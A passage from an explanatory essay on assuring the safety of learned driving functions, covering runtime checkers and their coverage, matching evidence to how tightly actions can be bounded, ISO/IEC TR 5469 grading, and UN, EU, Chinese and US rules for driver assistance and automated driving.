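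Terrosi and colleagues measured coverage of 54 to 76% on a driving network's own errors. This range is probably the better guide to what a simple checker can do for an immature model, though their monitor only checked for objects ahead and could not assess a planned path. A layer like Waymo's or NVIDIA's should catch more, but neither company has given a coverage figure in its descriptions of the design.

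### Why fleet crash rates cannot isolate the checker

A fleet's crash rate reflects the combined quality of the model, the checker and any human supervisor. The table shows four hypothetical cars that each crash once per million kilometres, assuming the checker and the driver fail independently.

| Design | Dangerous errors per million km | Checker prevents | Driver prevents | Crashes per million km |
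|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good model alone | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Weaker model with checker | 100 | 99% | – | 1 |
| Weaker model with driver | 100 | – | 99% | 1 |
| Weaker model with both | 100 | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The last column alone does not show whether removing the checker would change nothing or make the car crash a hundred times as often. Tesla similarly attributes its low collision rates to the driver, the monitoring, the system limits and the model together, and says that judging FSD by its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent the design.

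Comparing companies does not help either. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, a larger improvement than Tesla's. But Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, drive only in chosen areas and have no driver. Any of these could account for the difference. The two companies also count different kinds of crashes and compare their results with different groups of human drivers.

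To measure the checker's contribution directly, a company would have to switch it off in some cars, which would be hard to justify on public roads. It could instead record every path the checker rejects and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. If 990 of the rejected paths would have ended in a crash, and the fleet had ten crashes that the checker failed to prevent, the checker's coverage would be 99%. The simulated drivers have to react as real ones would, and the company also has to count the crashes caused by needless braking. NVIDIA's 2% is a starting point for this kind of calculation, but it is the share of all paths that the filter rejects, including any that would have hurt no one.

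## Matching trust to how tightly actions can be bounded

A carmaker has to decide how much evidence to demand of a learned component before release, even if it cannot measure what its checker contributes. One principle is to base this on the worst harm the component could cause within its enforced bounds, not on its average performance. An enforced bound is a restriction that still holds when the component errs, such as a torque cap, a map of permitted roads or a runtime safety wrapper.

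A song recommender can need almost no safety evidence even if one in five of its suggestions is wrong. A driving model that makes one dangerous error in a million kilometres is better software by any ordinary measure, but it may need a great deal of evidence.

Suppose a regulator tolerates one death per 100 million kilometres from a steering function, and one bruise per million. If the component's errors can kill, testers need 300 million kilometres without an error to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. They need only 3 million for the same component if a cap on its authority ensures that its errors can only bruise.

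The cap can fail too. If it fails for one error in 100, a component that errs once per million kilometres causes a potentially fatal event once per 100 million kilometres, the highest rate the regulator tolerates. If the cap fails for one error in ten, the component has to err ten times less often to meet the same limit, and the test has to cover 30 million kilometres. Engineers therefore have to establish how reliable the cap is before they relax the requirements on the AI.

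### The premises

The principle assumes that harm depends on what a component can do, that engineers can assure limits on its actions with more confidence than they can assure its learned behaviour, and that those limits hold on the road.

The harm a component can cause depends on what it can do, if that includes failing to act and influencing people. A lane-centring system can cause harm if it stops steering in a bend, as can an assistant that distracts the driver but never operates the brakes.

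How much confidence a bound deserves depends on what it has to measure. A torque clamp needs only the command, but a rule against steering towards cyclists relies on a network to detect them, so it is about as hard to assure as that network.

The same difficulty affects whether bounds hold in operation, because the National Academies committee warned that learned detectors can misjudge the edge of the ODD. Ullrich and colleagues want engineers to keep checking such assumptions after release. When one fails, engineers can either narrow the system's scope until the assumption holds again or change the method. Waymo narrowed its scope when it stopped driving on freeways.

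### How ISO and the IEC grade AI

In 2024, ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published a grading scheme along these lines in a technical report, TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged. TR 5469 covers safety-related electronics in any industry, and the scheme is an example, not a requirement.

The scheme first grades AI by how engineers use it. The last column of the table adds illustrations from cars.

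| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | Learned emergency braking |
| A2 | Works in such a system but cannot make decisions automatically | Diagnosis of a failing brake sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development; at B1 the resulting function can decide automatically, at B2 it cannot | A tool that helps write braking software |
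| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A driving model whose errors make a separate emergency brake act |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A song recommender in an isolated partition |

The other grade measures how far engineers can assure the technology. In Class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, they know of no sufficient methods. One component can span several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely Class II or III.

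At Level D, where the AI cannot affect safety, existing standards are enough for every class of technology, and the AI may keep learning while in use. At every other level, learning has to end before release, and Class II technology must meet extra requirements. For Class III, ISO and the IEC knew of no suitable methods when they published the report, so this technology is acceptable only at Level D.

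A driving model inside a full wrapper fits Level C best, because ISO and the IEC illustrate that level with an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Even a very good wrapper does not move the model to Level D, so engineers still need some way to assure it. This is consistent with the finding that retraining can change a wrapper's coverage.

Neither grade accounts for the severity of harm. A Level A1 function that can bruise someone gets the same grade as one that can kill, so engineers still need a hazard analysis to determine how much risk reduction each requires. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a similar division in the automotive standards, where engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 when AI contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function.

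ISO and the IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. The British standards body BSI says it is needed because existing functional safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI, and industries find it hard to adopt the technology without requirements that do. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, the first part will set requirements for AI within a safety function, AI as a development tool, and conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. A runtime safety wrapper without learned components belongs to the last group. The third part will give examples of application. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the page of the Serbian standards body ISS.

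### Four questions for five functions

A designer can apply the principle to a particular function by asking whether capping its commands would make them harmless. If not, something has to recognise a dangerous action, a safe response has to be possible in the time left, and a person or system has to carry out that response.

| Function | Would a cap make its commands harmless? | Can anything recognise a violation? | Is there a safe response in time? | Who or what provides it? |
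|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin assistant | Yes, apart from distraction | Yes, a list of permitted actions is enough | Yes, refuse the command | A permission check |
| Lane centring | Only if the driver is attentive | Yes, a driver who is watching | Yes, if the driver steers back within about a second | The driver |
| Emergency braking | No, it has to brake hard | Only a second view of the road | Releasing the brakes after a false alarm; braking by hand after a miss | A second sensor or the driver |
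| Motorway system without supervision | No | Yes for most solid obstacles, if sensors see far enough | Often, by braking in lane | The car, and later the driver |
| Robotaxi | No | Not reliably for gestures or people trapped under the car | Sometimes, but stopping can also do harm | The car, and later remote staff |

The cabin assistant is the only system that can be accepted on the basis of limits on its authority. A carmaker can leave the language model's accuracy out of the safety case as long as a permission check controls what the model can operate. The car whose headlights went out in February 2026 lacked a sufficient check. Distraction needs separate evidence, because limiting the assistant's commands does not limit what the driver listens to.

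Lane centring needs more evidence, much of it about drivers. The cap on sideways acceleration protects drivers who correct the steering within about a second, so even a carmaker with better lane detection has to show that its monitoring keeps drivers attentive enough to do that.

A motorway system that drives without supervision cannot rely on the driver to handle urgent problems, and those problems are harder to recognise at higher speeds. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs 43 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 181 metres from 130 km/h, so at the higher speed the monitor has to recognise an obstacle more than four times as far away. BMW's first system of this kind drives at up to 60 km/h, so its engineers can base the safety case on shorter-range evidence.

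A robotaxi has the fewest external bounds that engineers can prove in advance. A map can keep it out of some areas, and a wrapper can stop it for many solid objects, but the driving system still has to control everything a driver does. Most of the evidence for its safety must therefore come from testing the whole driving system, and testing it again after updates. Waymo's millions of driverless miles are evidence of this kind, and a song recommender would need far less.

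### When the bound defeats the purpose

Bounds tight enough to guarantee safety can make a function useless. ISO and the IEC warn in TR 5469 that simple limits on a learned component's output can restrict it so much that it behaves like the limiter, leaving no reason to use machine learning.

Emergency braking illustrates the problem. Suppose a designer allows braking at 8 m/s² for only half a second unless a second sensor confirms the obstacle. A false alarm on a motorway then slows the car by about 14 km/h, and a driver 30 metres behind would take roughly seven seconds to close the gap. But if the second sensor misses a real pedestrian, a car doing 50 km/h slows only to 36 km/h before the brakes release. That halves the energy of the impact, whereas uninterrupted braking would have stopped the car in about 12 metres.

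A safety envelope that depends on the situation, such as a barrier function, can give the driving model more freedom. But the designer must provide more evidence for the envelope, because it now depends on measuring the distance to the obstacle correctly. The principle allows this choice but requires the carmaker to assure the perception on which the envelope depends, even if the driving model itself then needs less evidence.

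### Bounded commands and unbounded outcomes

A limit on each command does not limit the combined effect of a series of commands. With acceleration capped at 1 m/s², a stationary car can still reach 36 km/h in ten seconds. ISO and the IEC say that for systems with dynamics, a range of permitted outputs for each input is usually not enough. Danger depends on the system's state, which does not respond instantly to a new command. A designer therefore has to bound the speed and position the car can reach, as the switching rule for wrappers does.

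Outcomes also depend on how many cars act at once. A gentle stop is one of the most modest actions a robotaxi can take, and one stopped car is usually only a nuisance. But if a power cut makes a thousand robotaxis stop at dead traffic lights, they could block ambulances across a city, even though each car stays within its limits. Waymo had a milder version of this problem during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

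This objection makes the principle harder to apply but does not refute it. The "worst harm" has to include what happens after the command, how people react, and errors that occur across a whole fleet at once. Listing every outcome of a clamped command is harder than verifying the clamp itself, which engineers can do in an afternoon.

### Crashes that restriction fails to prevent

Human driving is dangerous too. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 39,345 deaths in American traffic in 2024. If a system would prevent three injury crashes per million miles, a regulator who holds it back for what would have been 100 million miles of its driving allows about 300 injury crashes that it would have prevented. Emergency braking roughly halves front-to-rear crashes, but cars would probably still lack it if regulators had first demanded proof that it would never brake wrongly on a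 motorway.

The defender's best answer is that the principle sets how much evidence a component needs and does not ban anything. A carmaker with too little evidence can release the system with tighter bounds, such as fewer roads or lower speeds, and loosen them as evidence arrives. This reduces the harm caused by caution but does not eliminate it. The objection succeeds against a strict version that gives average performance no weight. Average performance is a poor guide to how bad the next error could be, but a regulator needs it to judge how much harm a delay will do.

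Averages can also hide an increase in harm to one group. Suppose a fleet of automated cars reduces deaths in a city from 100 a year to 60, while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. Pedestrians are then 50% more likely to die, even though total deaths have fallen. Koopman, who criticised Cruise's decision to let its car pull over after a crash, holds that acceptable safety requires more than the absence of unreasonable risk. On this view, a carmaker must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and a good overall record does not excuse negligent driving in a particular situation.

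Koopman's requirement strengthens the case for bounding a car's actions. A school-zone speed limit protects a particular group whatever the fleet's average safety record, and anyone can check whether the car obeyed it. But the requirement also reveals a gap in the principle of matching trust to bounds. The worst harm a component can cause may be the same for everyone, while its errors mostly affect pedestrians. Regulators who accept Koopman's argument would have to ask for safety evidence for each group.

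### UN rules for driver assistance

UN Regulation 171, which governs Level 2 systems, was in force in late 2026. It caps sideways acceleration and jerk, requires the car to monitor the driver's attention, and makes the driver the main fallback, with emergency braking as the second.

The regulation also relies on the driver where its drafters could not specify the system's behaviour. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a system may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules when it carries out a manoeuvre that it started or the driver confirmed, but the driver's continued involvement is "deemed to compensate for this". When the driver starts the manoeuvre, the system only assists and need not ensure that the manoeuvre is legal.

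The same text warns that overreliance on the system could become a safety risk, and links that risk to how good the system is. If the principle is applied strictly, a better system with a less attentive driver needs more evidence than the system it replaces, because its actions are less tightly bounded. A carmaker that cites falling error rates as a reason for lighter scrutiny has not accounted for the driver's attention.

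These rules were still changing. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 171 among the regulations that the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026, along with those on steering, emergency braking and automated lane keeping.

### UN rules for automated driving

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum approved two rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 uses type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before sale and other participating countries recognise the decision. The parallel Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country when that country writes it into its own law. The country may then use type approval or let manufacturers certify their own cars, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle security company.

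News reports described both rules as adopted, but Regulation 185 was not in force in early December 2026, because the United Nations had given participating countries until the end of January 2027 to object.

The rules leave manufacturers to set most of the bounds. The draft's central requirement, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer uses a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each, to argue that its system meets this requirement. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" and notes that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

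Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), describes the UN rules' approach as technology neutral. A carmaker can therefore base its safety case on a proven wrapper, the driving model's own record, or both. The rules allow but do not require graded trust, so the authority reviewing the safety case decides whether the carmaker must provide more evidence for a model whose actions are loosely bounded.

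For monitoring, manufacturers must audit their safety management, fit a data recorder and report serious occurrences after release. For fallback, the rules distinguish systems that can hand over to a person in the car from those that cannot. A system that can hand over must first check that the person is ready. If the person does not respond, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

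The fallback clauses were among the least settled. GlobalAutoRegs records an April 2026 proposal that removed an explanation of how fallback should differ between the two kinds of system, because the drafting group had not fully explored the question. It also records that SAE pointed out the same month that the draft did not require a report under this heading if the car reached its risk condition but came into conflict with others on the way. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian during such a manoeuvre. The injury itself would presumably count as a serious occurrence, but a near miss might go unreported, and engineers need reports of near misses to judge a fallback before it hurts someone.

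The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

### The European Union, China and the United States

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's current consolidated text, dated 24 March 2026, requires a stable stop as the fallback and bars even remote staff from driving the car.

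The EU applies the UN rules for driver assistance but allows exemptions for new technology. Tesla used this route to seek exemptions from Regulation 171, in effect offering evidence from its fleet in exchange for a looser bound. The principle allows this only if the evidence covers the worst manoeuvres that the old limit ruled out, and mileage with an attentive driver provides little evidence about those.

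In December 2025, China's industry ministry issued its first permits for Level 3 cars. The permits cover two models and restrict each to particular roads and a top speed of 50 or 80 km/h. A car can check these limits with a map and wheel sensors.

A more general Chinese project would limit how often the AI itself may fail. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports that China's standards administration has approved work on an international standard, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. Li Bo, a researcher at the country's automotive standards institute, says the target is at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would then divide this allowance among the AI subsystems for different scenarios. The project only began in September 2026, and a technical standard of this kind does not decide which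 cars may be sold.

At an average of 50 km/h, a car covers 500,000 kilometres in 10,000 hours. American drivers in 2013 covered about 148 million kilometres per death, so a car that just met the target would match them only if no more than about one failure in 300 were fatal. Most of that reduction from failures to deaths has to come from the fallback. Designers could also apply the principle by dividing the allowed failures unequally among subsystems, with a larger share for components whose errors a wrapper reliably stops and a smaller share for those whose errors go straight to the steering.

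In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which regulators wrote mainly for cars with human drivers. The Congressional Research Service found in March 2026 that nobody had a standardised way to evaluate the safety of Level 2 to Level 4 systems. NHTSA had proposed several rules on automation and completed one. Its main tools are investigations and recalls, and states add their own rules. American regulators therefore often set bounds after a system is on the road, as California did when it banned Waymo from its freeways.
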